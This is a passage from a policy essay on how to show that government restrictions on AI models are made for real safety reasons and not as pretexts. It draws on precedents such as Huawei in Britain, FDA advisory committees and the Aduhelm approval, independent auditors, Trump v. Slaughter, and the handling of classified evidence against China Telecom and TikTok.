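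There are practical reasons to exclude open-weight models. A government can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over a developer in Beijing. The exclusion would also be hard to use against a particular critic, because it depends on how a company distributes its models. But it favors one group of companies over another, and it leaves out models that may be more dangerous than their test scores suggest, since users can remove the safeguards.

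In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, given initial access. It was well behind the best American models, which achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks while Kimi K3 achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks, and Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

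Even if a regulator can't restrict open models, it should include them in its comparisons. Leaving them out would make closed models seem to add more danger than they do. In Anthropic's review of Amazon's report, one of the models that matched Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, an open model that no order could have withdrawn.

### Huawei in Britain

Telecommunications provides an example of a government examining one supplier thoroughly and its competitors hardly at all. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, opened and funded a center in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its products. From 2014 a board led by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, supervised the center and published annual reports.

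The 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. In one mobile base-station product, the center found 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, some of them long out of date. British officials blamed bad engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. No such center examined equipment from Ericsson or Nokia, the companies most likely to replace Huawei, so nobody could tell from the reports whether Huawei's software was worse than theirs or just more closely inspected. In 2019 an American security company, Finite State, compared a Huawei network switch with similar products from Arista and Juniper and found Huawei's less secure in nearly every category, but Arista and Juniper were not Huawei's main rivals in mobile networks.

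The British government knew about the defects when it decided, in January 2020, to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. In May the US Commerce Department stopped chipmakers around the world from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. In July Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

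Ministers said that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar chips and that Britain could no longer vouch for its products, which is a coherent safety reason. Critics thought Britain had given in to American pressure, and President Trump publicly took credit for persuading countries to drop Huawei. The center's findings can't show which explanation is right, because they had not changed between January and July. To test the official reason, outsiders would have needed to see how Britain treated another supplier that suddenly had to change its chips.

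### The American Covered List

The United States restricts telecommunications equipment without a comparative test. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk, and it refuses to authorize new equipment on the list. The FCC adds to the list when Congress or a national-security agency has found such a risk. The first list, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The FCC later added the Russian security company Kaspersky and several Chinese telephone companies.

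The FCC has defined more recent additions by place of production instead of by company. In December 2025 it added drones and critical drone parts made in any foreign country, and in March 2026 it added foreign-made consumer routers. People may keep using models that the FCC has already authorized.

A rule based on country of origin is hard to use against one critic, because it applies equally to a Chinese drone and a Swiss one. But it is weak evidence that safety is the motive, since an ally's well-made router may be safer than a carelessly made domestic one, and the rule protects American manufacturers. Officials can also exempt particular foreign products, so they may still decide case by case. For AI, a list based on origin would not cover the most contentious cases, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American.

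### Speed and differences between models

A regulator can make uniform testing fast enough for an emergency by routinely testing existing models and keeping their scores, so that only the new model has to be tested. Starting from scratch would be too slow. CAISI's record suggests that testing a new model takes weeks at most. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI's assessment, which includes scores for three leading American models, is dated July 8. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was quicker. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the government could probably have run a comparison while it was in force, even if it could not have done so before issuing it.

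The objection that models differ too much for one test to be fair is harder to answer. One company may offer a powerful model only to vetted hospitals, while another sells a slightly weaker one to everybody. The regulator can use the same tests and still treat the two differently, but it must say which differences count, such as the number of users or the strength of the safeguards, and weigh them the same way for every company.

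The first model to pass a dangerous threshold will look as if it gives a large uplift, whoever makes it, because there is no comparable model on the market. Once the regulator allows it to be sold, it becomes part of the baseline, and a rival model released a month later shows hardly any uplift. A rule based only on uplift would therefore burden whichever company is ahead and let its followers through, so an official who disliked the leader could single it out while applying the rule correctly. One remedy is to put the same conditions on every model that reaches the first one's level within, say, six months.

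The Commerce Department could write such a rule for AI exports under its existing system. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical parameters that concern it across AI models and publish a control in a category it already uses for new technologies. Every developer would then know the threshold, and a company that received an order could compare its scores with those of rivals that did not.

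## Evaluators independent of government and industry

People who doubt a regulator will also doubt a test that its own staff ran. The CAISI staff who tested Fable 5 worked for the commerce secretary who had restricted it, so any finding in the company's favor would have embarrassed their boss. A tester is more convincing if neither the regulator's political superiors nor the companies control its funding, appointment or right to publish.

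### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. Outsiders can look up who pays it, who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who controls its access to models, and who can stop it from publishing. They can also ask whether anyone else could repeat its tests.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who appoints and removes its leaders | Who grants access to models | Who can stop publication | Can others repeat the tests? |
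|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Congress, through the Commerce Department | The administration | Developers, by voluntary agreement | The administration | Only those that use public benchmarks |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The British government | Developers, voluntarily | The British government | Partly, because its testing software is public |
| METR | Donors | Its own board | Developers, voluntarily | A developer, if METR has agreed to it | Partly, because METR publishes its methods |
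| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | The company | The company | The company | Probably not |

None of the four evaluators has a legal right to examine a model. A developer can therefore prevent a test by refusing access, and a government can prevent one by pressuring the developer to refuse.

Repeatable tests can make up for other weaknesses, because a biased evaluator risks exposure if a rival laboratory can run the same tasks on the same model. Repeating a test is harder with AI than with medicines, since developers often update or withdraw their models. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the version tested, and the evaluator would have to keep the settings it used and the model's full answers.

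Whether independence from government or from industry matters more depends on what people suspect. If they think the government is punishing a critic, they should worry about an evaluator that needs government money. An evaluator paid by an AI company won't reassure people who think the government is sparing that company, even if the evaluator is independent of politicians.

### CAISSI and the White House

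The American center never had much formal independence. It is a division of the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also the center's acting director.

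Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said in a statement that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

The Information published an earlier, more detailed account in October. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), three senior CAISSI officials were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. If so, the White House was already helping to run the center when the government restricted Fable 5 in June.

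Such a move can have innocent reasons. A White House official cited coordination problems, and some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings in the future, but they are not accusing officials of having done so.

A more immediate problem is that CAISI stopped making its reports public, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Its published assessments of Chinese models had been some of the best evidence that it was even-handed. Even careful testing can't reassure anyone if nobody outside the government may read the results.

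### The British institute's place in the queue

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, is an obvious place to seek a second opinion on an American restriction because it does not answer to the American president. Since 2024 it has offered Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, for free, which makes it easier for other laboratories to check its work.

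In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official said the United States wanted to make its own systems secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that it should go first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said it was working with the government to widen access quickly.

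The official's reason is sensible, since a model that finds unknown flaws in American networks is dangerous until someone fixes them. But because the request sets no deadline, the American tester could decide when the British one may start, and a restriction could end before anyone in London had seen the model. Cairncross would also help run the American tester while his office, which made the request, influenced when the British one could start. A fixed delay would address the security concern with fewer drawbacks, for example if the institute received each model 14 days after CAISSI, regardless of what CAISSI had found.

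Britain is not neutral either. It signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, its institute cannot get access to models without their goodwill, and its ministers may not want to contradict Washington in public.

### METR and the hired auditors

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. It relies on donations and doesn't charge developers for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. It had less independence in publishing its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report first. METR disclosed this and added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. Other evaluators would do well to disclose such approvals too, so that readers can discount the reports accordingly.

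The companies that signed the White House accord in September will have much more control over their evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal safety controls work. The auditor sends its reports to an independent committee of the company's board. The accord imposes no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

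The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the signatories will hire their auditors by December 31 and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31. However, Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force that agreed on these dates, had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and written the risk assessment against it.

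An experiment with factories suggests that auditors report less accurately when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants hired private firms to measure their pollution. These auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant whose emissions were over the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

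AI companies could do something similar by paying into a common fund and having their auditors assigned at random. This would probably work less well, because a second team can remeasure smoke from a chimney but may honestly disagree with the first about whether a company's safety controls are adequate. There are also few qualified auditors, and some of them have worked for the companies.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Officials in Illinois don't owe their jobs to the president, and a developer can't stop the audits after a bad result.

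Independent audits examine companies, not regulators, so they can't directly reveal an official's motive. But yearly audits of every large developer would create a record from before any dispute between the government and a company. If the government then restricted one company over a weakness that auditors had also found in its rivals, outsiders could notice, if they could read enough of the audits.

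### What advisory committees can and can't do

For decades, the FDA has had outside experts judge its decisions in public. Its advisory committees consist mostly of academic doctors and statisticians, who hear from the manufacturer and the agency's staff and then vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, examined all 376 FDA advisory committee meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than the committee, and disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. An AI regulator that overruled its outside evaluators one time in five would therefore act much like the FDA, and a single departure would be weak evidence of its motive. Overruling a nearly unanimous panel to help a company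 is much rarer and deserves more suspicion.

In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, against the advice of its committee of outside experts. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. It then analyzed more data and found a small benefit in one trial but none in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

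The agency approved Aduhelm the following June for a different reason. The drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the FDA considered this reasonably likely to help patients. At the meeting, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid in that way. Three committee members resigned in protest. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities."

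FDA staff and Biogen wrote the committee's main briefing document together, although the agency's statistician disagreed with its conclusions. So the committee did not hear the company's case and the agency's criticism as separate arguments. The FDA also appoints the members, writes the questions and largely decides when to call a meeting, though for a new drug it must consult a committee or explain why it hasn't.

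The committee couldn't stop a lenient decision, but its public vote gave other institutions good reason to ignore it. Some leading hospitals declined to give the drug, Medicare paid for it only in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

### Bribes and grudges

An evaluator's staff can also have private reasons to be unfair. In the 1980s, the first company to sell a generic drug could make a great deal of money, and FDA reviewers had some influence over whose application moved fastest. Mylan, a manufacturer that thought its rivals were getting special treatment, hired private detectives, who searched a reviewer's household trash. Mylan took the evidence to Congress in 1988. Several FDA employees pleaded guilty to accepting illegal gifts or payments from manufacturers. Investigators also found that some companies had faked their tests, for example by submitting the brand-name drug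 as a sample of their own.

Afterwards the FDA reviewed generic applications in the order they arrived and inspected factories before approval. From 1991 it could suspend the review of a company's applications if it suspected fraud, until it had checked the data. The Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992 required the FDA to bar people convicted of felonies connected with drug approval from working for drug companies. Reviewing applications in order is probably the most useful of these reforms for AI testing, because a reviewer who has to take the next file can't sell a place at the front of the queue. A competitor discovered the favoritism, which the companies that benefited had no reason to report.

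A personal grudge is harder to trace than a bribe. George Tidmarsh became the FDA's top drug regulator in July 2025. In late September he wrote on LinkedIn that a lupus drug made by Aurinia Pharmaceuticals had "significant toxicity" and had not been shown to help patients. Aurinia's shares fell about 20%. He deleted the post and later said it expressed only his own views.

In a lawsuit filed on November 2, 2025, Aurinia said that its chairman, Kevin Tang, had asked Tidmarsh to resign from three companies in or around 2019. Bloomberg's *Top FDA Drug Regulator Leaves, Agency Cites Personal Conduct* (2025) reports that Aurinia accused Tidmarsh of a "longstanding personal vendetta" and of pushing the FDA to act against thyroid drugs whose active ingredient came from another of Tang's companies. Aurinia also alleged that he then tried to solicit a bribe from that company.

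The health department had put Tidmarsh on leave two days earlier, citing "serious concerns about his personal conduct." Fierce Biotech reported that this followed a complaint from Tang. The department announced his resignation on the day of the lawsuit, but RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that he disputed having resigned. Tidmarsh told the *New York Times* he thought the real cause was that he had questioned the legality of a program to speed up some drug approvals. In late October 2026 he sued in turn. BioCentury's *Former CDER Director Tidmarsh says Prasad orchestrated ouster* reports that he accuses Aurinia and Tang of defamation and alleges that Vinay Prasad, then also a senior FDA official, solicited the accusations against him.

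No court is known to have ruled on any of these claims. Law360's *Aurinia Pharmaceuticals Inc. et al v. Tidmarsh* (2025) lists two articles about the suit, from November and December 2025, and neither summary mentions a ruling. Aurinia seeks punitive damages among other relief, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual report (2026).

The thyroid drugs had never gone through FDA approval, so the agency had a good reason to act against them regardless of who made the ingredients. Even if Aurinia is right about Tidmarsh's motive, a scientist who checked the agency's reasoning might have found nothing wrong with it. Federal ethics rules probably would not have caught the problem either, because they focus on financial interests and recent employers, and Tidmarsh had broken with Tang about six years earlier. Testing bodies could ask senior staff to declare past disputes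 with the companies they judge, and have someone else sign decisions about those companies.

### Trump v. Slaughter

For most of a century, American lawmakers protected expert agencies from the president by putting several commissioners in charge of each. The commissioners served staggered terms, and the president could dismiss them only for a good reason, as Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

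In March 2025 President Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. He explained in a letter that her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overturned the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the earlier Court had relied on an "almost fictional view" of the FTC, HR Dive reported. He reasoned that because the FTC exercises executive power, the president must be free to remove its members. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gave presidents "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" they are supposed to carry out, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

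The decision directly strikes down only the FTC's protection, but FindLaw notes that its reasoning threatens similar rules at many other commissions. Members of at least eight agencies had sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The Federal Reserve's protection survived, and in a companion case the Court did not let Trump remove one of its governors, the National Constitution Center reported. Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress may not involve executive power, but his examples were the Federal Reserve and the federal courts, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

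Congress therefore probably can't give the power to restrict AI models to a safety commission whose members the president can't fire at will. The argument for protecting members from being fired at will would be stronger if the commission only tested models and published the results, because it wouldn't give anyone orders, but no court has accepted that argument since the ruling.

Congress could more safely put the evaluator in its own branch of government. The president can't remove the head of the Government Accountability Office, whose investigators exposed the FDA's unusual treatment of Plan B. The Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A congressional testing office could therefore examine a model and publish its findings but not restrict the model, a power an evaluator doesn't need. The office would need a legal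 right of access to models, and a congressional majority loyal to the president could still cut its budget.

### Several evaluators, foreign evaluators and opposing teams

A regulator can also avoid relying on any one evaluator. Suppose three evaluators check a finding that a model is dangerous. Each confirms a true finding 90% of the time, and confirms a false one 30% of the time through error or pressure. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the three reach their conclusions independently.

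| What the evaluators report | Chance if the finding is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator confirms it | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| At least two of three confirm it | 97% | 22% | 4.5 |
| All three confirm it | 73% | 3% | 27 |

Requiring all three evaluators to agree gives much stronger evidence but would block more than a quarter of justified restrictions. A regulator could act on two confirmations and publish all three reports, so readers could see any disagreement. However, if one office can put pressure on all three evaluators, they will tend to be wrong together, and their agreement may be little stronger evidence than one evaluator's finding. CAISSI, the British institute and METR have different funders, but they all get the models they test from the same few developers.

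Foreign evaluators are useful because the president can't fire them. In December 2021, for example, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended against approving Biogen's drug Aduhelm. The committee had the company's data because Biogen wanted to sell the drug in Europe. Evaluators are much less likely to lose access to data when a company must provide it to enter a market than when they depend on the company's goodwill. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act give it similar leverage. But Americans who already think that European regulators target American companies won't trust the Commission to confirm a restriction on one. They would have more reason to believe a European finding that an American model was safe.

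The government and the restricted company could each appoint a team of testers, and neither team would need to be neutral. Both would get the same version of the model, the same computing budget and the same evidence. Before testing, they would agree on an experiment whose result could prove either side wrong. Each team would then publish its conclusions. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, both sides could have agreed to run the blogger thezvi's proposed experiment on difficult software.

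This design suits a company that is fighting a restriction and can afford good testers. A small developer might need public money for its team. The design fails when the government and the company both want a lenient result, as the joint briefing document suggests happened with Aduhelm. The opposing team then has to come from somewhere else, such as a nonprofit or a competitor. A competitor has a selfish motive to find fault, but Mylan had one too and still produced good evidence.

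## Disclosing the evidence, including secret evidence

If the regulator publishes its evidence, skeptics don't have to rely on an evaluator's word. The restricted company, its rivals and its critics can look for mistakes themselves, and they have good reasons to look hard. But with AI, some of the evidence would also help attackers.

### What a disclosure has to contain

If a regulator says only that a model threatens national security, outsiders have nothing to check. A useful disclosure has five parts, and the regulator can publish most of each.

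| Part | What outsiders can check with it | What the regulator may have to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The finding: what the model did, and how often | Whether the result meets the published criterion | A working jailbreak, or software flaws that nobody has fixed |
| The method: model version, type of task, computing budget, scoring | Whether the test was fair and others could repeat it | The individual tasks |
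| Results for comparable models | Whether a rival did as badly and escaped restriction | Rivals' trade secrets |
| Dissenting views | Whether the staff agreed, and who overruled them | The names of junior staff |
| Conditions for lifting the restriction | Whether the regulator lifts it once the company has met them | Usually nothing |

The conditions for lifting a restriction are the easiest part to publish and among the most informative. An official who fears a particular danger can usually describe what would remove it, but one who wants to hurt the company would rather not, because the company might then do it. The Commerce Department lifted its June order on Anthropic's models without saying which changes had persuaded it, so nobody could tell whether a rival would have had to make the same ones. An honest regulator may not yet know how to fix a new danger, but it can at least publish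 the date on which it will decide.

### What drug regulators publish

Since 2007, American law has required the FDA to publish the file behind many of its approvals. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency has 30 days to release this "action package." The package must include a summary that records disagreements among the reviewers and how the agency resolved them. Managers may not alter a scientist's review once it is final.

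Regulators often worry that staff will stop writing frankly if outsiders can read their disagreements, but at least some FDA reviewers still do. When the agency approved Aduhelm, the documents it released showed that its statistics office had opposed the approval.

The packages also let outsiders compare what companies publish with what the regulator knows. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with journal articles on the same trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, but 48 of the 51 published trials looked positive in the journals, because the companies had left most of the unsuccessful ones unpublished or written them up as successes. The comparison reflects well on the FDA, and it was possible only because the FDA's reviews were public.

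For most of its history, the FDA explained its approvals in public but left companies to explain its rejections. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites an internal analysis from 2015, which found that companies announcing a rejection had left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the FDA had asked for a new clinical trial, companies left that out about 40% of the time. A company that calls an AI restriction a pretext may be just as selective, so an honest regulator has reason to publish the letter it sent the company.

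The FDA began to do this in July 2025, when it released more than 200 "complete response letters," which tell a company why the FDA won't approve a drug as things stand. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, pointed out that most were already public, since they concerned drugs that the FDA had later approved. The real change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly. It removed trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but kept the companies' names. According to PharmaVoice, the letters revealed discrepancies between what Corcept Therapeutics had told investors about the rejection of one of its drugs and what the FDA had written.

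The FDA paused its releases of complete response letters in April 2026, after the law firm Covington & Burling became involved, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. It published 14 more letters in July and, in October, promised to be as forthcoming as possible about its reasons. Six weeks later it seemed to have stopped publishing the letters again, according to Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. One lawyer, Eva Temkin, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The FDA has asked Congress for explicit authority.

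Nothing suggests that the FDA stopped in order to hide a particular decision. But an official who can pause disclosure at will could do it when a letter would embarrass him. Congress requires the FDA to publish approval packages, so the agency can't stop publishing those as easily.

An AI regulator would probably publish its restrictions, because it has to defend them, and nothing about the models it cleared, which is the opposite of the FDA's old habit. Outsiders could then check whether it had been too strict but not whether it had been too lenient, so it should publish the same kind of report on the models it clears as on those it restricts.

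### The European approach

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) goes further than the FDA by releasing the companies' own evidence. Since October 2016 it has published the study reports, trial protocols and statistical methods behind applications, whatever their outcome. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports 5,370 documents published from 92 procedures that year.

The EMA's treatment of trade secrets is a good model for AI. *Clinical data publication* explains that the agency presumes that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. A company that wants to redact a passage has to justify it, and the agency reviews the request. The published version marks personal details with a light blue box and commercial secrets with a black one, so readers can see why each passage is missing. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026)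 reports a proposal for the FDA to copy this approach. Companies would have to justify each redaction by page and line, and the FDA would write a neutral summary whenever the redactions made a letter unreadable.

For *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, researchers screened 285 EMA reports on refused or withdrawn applications. They found 57 that mentioned an inspection of how a company had run its trials, and traced 58 of the 74 trials concerned to journal articles. The reports therefore let outsiders see what inspectors thought of research that doctors were reading.

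Comparing the agency's decisions with one another is harder. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* covers 2006 to 2024 and notes that reports differed in what they included about the trials, sometimes even about their design and control groups. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* notes that the public reports are a redacted and edited version of the committee's deliberations. Checking for selective enforcement requires comparing cases, so an AI regulator would do well to use the same report format for every model.

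The EMA also stopped publishing most clinical data at the end of 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and didn't resume for new medicines unrelated to COVID-19 until 2023.

### Why AI evidence is harder to publish

Unlike a report on an antidepressant trial, evidence of an AI model's dangerous abilities can help someone cause harm. A report that a model found a flaw in hospital software may lead criminals to the flaw before anyone fixes it. A transcript in which a model corrects someone's method for growing a pathogen gives its readers instructions for growing it. Even a list of the biological tasks a model does well shows a terrorist what to ask it.

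Experts can misjudge the danger of publishing evidence. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reconsidered after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. A regulator that withholds evidence therefore needs to set a date for reviewing that decision.

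Companies have secrets too, such as how their filters work or how they trained a model, and federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets without authority. A restricted company that says the restriction is a pretext can waive its own secrecy, and refusing to do so would cast doubt on its accusation. Its rivals don't have that incentive to waive theirs, and the regulator needs their results for comparison. But rivals have a weak claim to secrecy over scores from the regulator's own tests. CAISI has published scores for leading American models alongside scores for Chinese ones.

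The regulator might also rely on intelligence, as the White House may have done over Mythos in June, and publishing it could expose a source.

### Classified evidence against China Telecom

American courts have faced this problem in disputes over Chinese telecommunications and social media companies. China Telecom (Americas) is the US arm of a Chinese state-owned company. In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the company's permission to operate, and gave notice that they would use evidence from secret surveillance. The FCC let the company submit two written replies, totaling more than 130 pages, and revoked the permission in November 2021. It said the classified evidence supported its findings but was "not necessary" to them.

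The D.C. Circuit's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) upheld the order on the unclassified record alone. The company did not dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, that Chinese law required it to cooperate with state cybersecurity inspections, or that it could technically monitor and misroute American communications. The judges also found that the company had broken promises made in 2007, partly because people in China could still reach its US customer records. They did not require proof that the company had spied on anyone, since the FCC "need not wait for a risk to materialize."

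China Telecom asked for access to the government's files because the classified part might contain something in its favor. The judges read that part privately, only to check for this, and found nothing that helped the company. This was a modest check, because China Telecom's lawyers weren't there to explain why an innocuous-looking page might matter. In a companion decision, *USA v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022), the D.C. Circuit threw out a lower court's ruling on the surveillance evidence because the dispute no longer mattered.

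### Classified evidence against TikTok

The government filed classified material to defend the 2024 law on the sale of TikTok. TikTok's lawyers, who could see only a redacted version, tried to keep the material out. As an alternative, they proposed that the court appoint a special master, an outsider who would help it handle the secret filings (Vattikonda and Kelley, 2025, *The D.C. Circuit Court's TikTok Ban Decision, Explained*). The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 using only the public filings, so it did not have to decide whether a special master would have been an adequate safeguard.

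In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also relied on the public record alone. The justices were persuaded by the amount of data TikTok collected from 170 million American users and by Chinese laws that could force ByteDance to hand that data over. According to TikTok's *Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), the government had repeatedly admitted having no evidence that China had ever misused the data or manipulated what Americans saw. The Court answered that Congress could act on a reasonable inference about the future.

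The government's second reason for the law was that China might secretly influence what users saw. TikTok argued that this reason concerned speech and tainted the whole law. The Court applied a version of the counterfactual test and concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. It cited a House report that was mostly about data, and votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

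Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the decision to ignore the classified filing. He wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns" and suggested that Congress or the committee on court rules look for a better way to handle it.

A government that has to win on its public evidence has a strong reason to publish enough to win. But China Telecom and TikTok lost largely because of who owned them and what Chinese law required, which anyone could look up. An AI restriction is more likely to depend on test results. If the government classified those results and the court ignored them, an honest regulator could lose a case it deserved to win.

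Readers of either decision also could not tell whether the secret evidence was the real reason for it. An AI regulator could reduce this doubt by following the FCC and stating in every order whether the public evidence alone is enough to justify the restriction.

### Letting someone else see the evidence

When some of the evidence must stay secret, the agency can write an unclassified summary that leaves out the sources and the dangerous details. A judge compares the summary with the original, and the company responds to the summary. American criminal courts have worked this way since the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which allows a summary only if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself as the classified evidence would. Courts have applied weaker versions to other disputes. In Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment (2014), for example, the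 D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order against its purchase of wind farms.

A company can learn what it is accused of from a summary of secret evidence, but a summary doesn't prove the accusation. Anthropic says it didn't receive even that much in writing in June. Unless someone neutral has read the original, officials can leave out anything that would help the company.

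Another remedy is to show the whole file to a lawyer with a security clearance. Britain has used such lawyers, called "special advocates", since the late 1990s. The advocate reads the secret material and argues against it in a closed hearing, but generally can't discuss the case with the excluded party after reading the material. In a dispute over an AI model, the advocate would also need an engineer with a clearance who could rerun the test. If neither finds a serious fault, outsiders learn that someone whose job was to attack the evidence has tried, though they don't learn what the evidence was.

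The government also controls security clearances. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances held by people at Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and a federal judge struck the order down in May. The court rather than the agency should therefore choose the advocate, and a clearance should be hard to withdraw during a case.

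A legislative committee can inspect the file too. The D.C. Circuit noted that officials had briefed congressional committees several times while negotiating with TikTok. Such briefings are most useful when members of the opposing party attend, because they would gain by exposing a pretext. But officials choose what to present, and members may be unable to judge what they are shown. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate a secret surveillance program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff.

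A committee inspection would be better evidence if both parties could bring technical staff, request documents that officials had not offered, and publish a dissent that leaves out the secret details. If the parties then agreed, that would suggest that the file supports the restriction. Their agreement would not rule out selective enforcement unless the committee had also seen the files on rival models.

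### Opening the evidence later

Some evidence needs to stay secret only for a limited time. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A regulator could similarly set a release date in its order and leave a sealed copy of the evidence with a court, which would release it automatically on that date unless a judge granted an extension. A release date suits evidence about hacking better than evidence about biology, because a fix makes a software flaw much less dangerous, while a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous.

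Delayed release of the evidence can give outsiders everything they need to test the finding. It comes too late to prevent a company from losing sales, and the official responsible may have left office by then. Still, an official who knows the evidence will become public has some reason not to exaggerate it.

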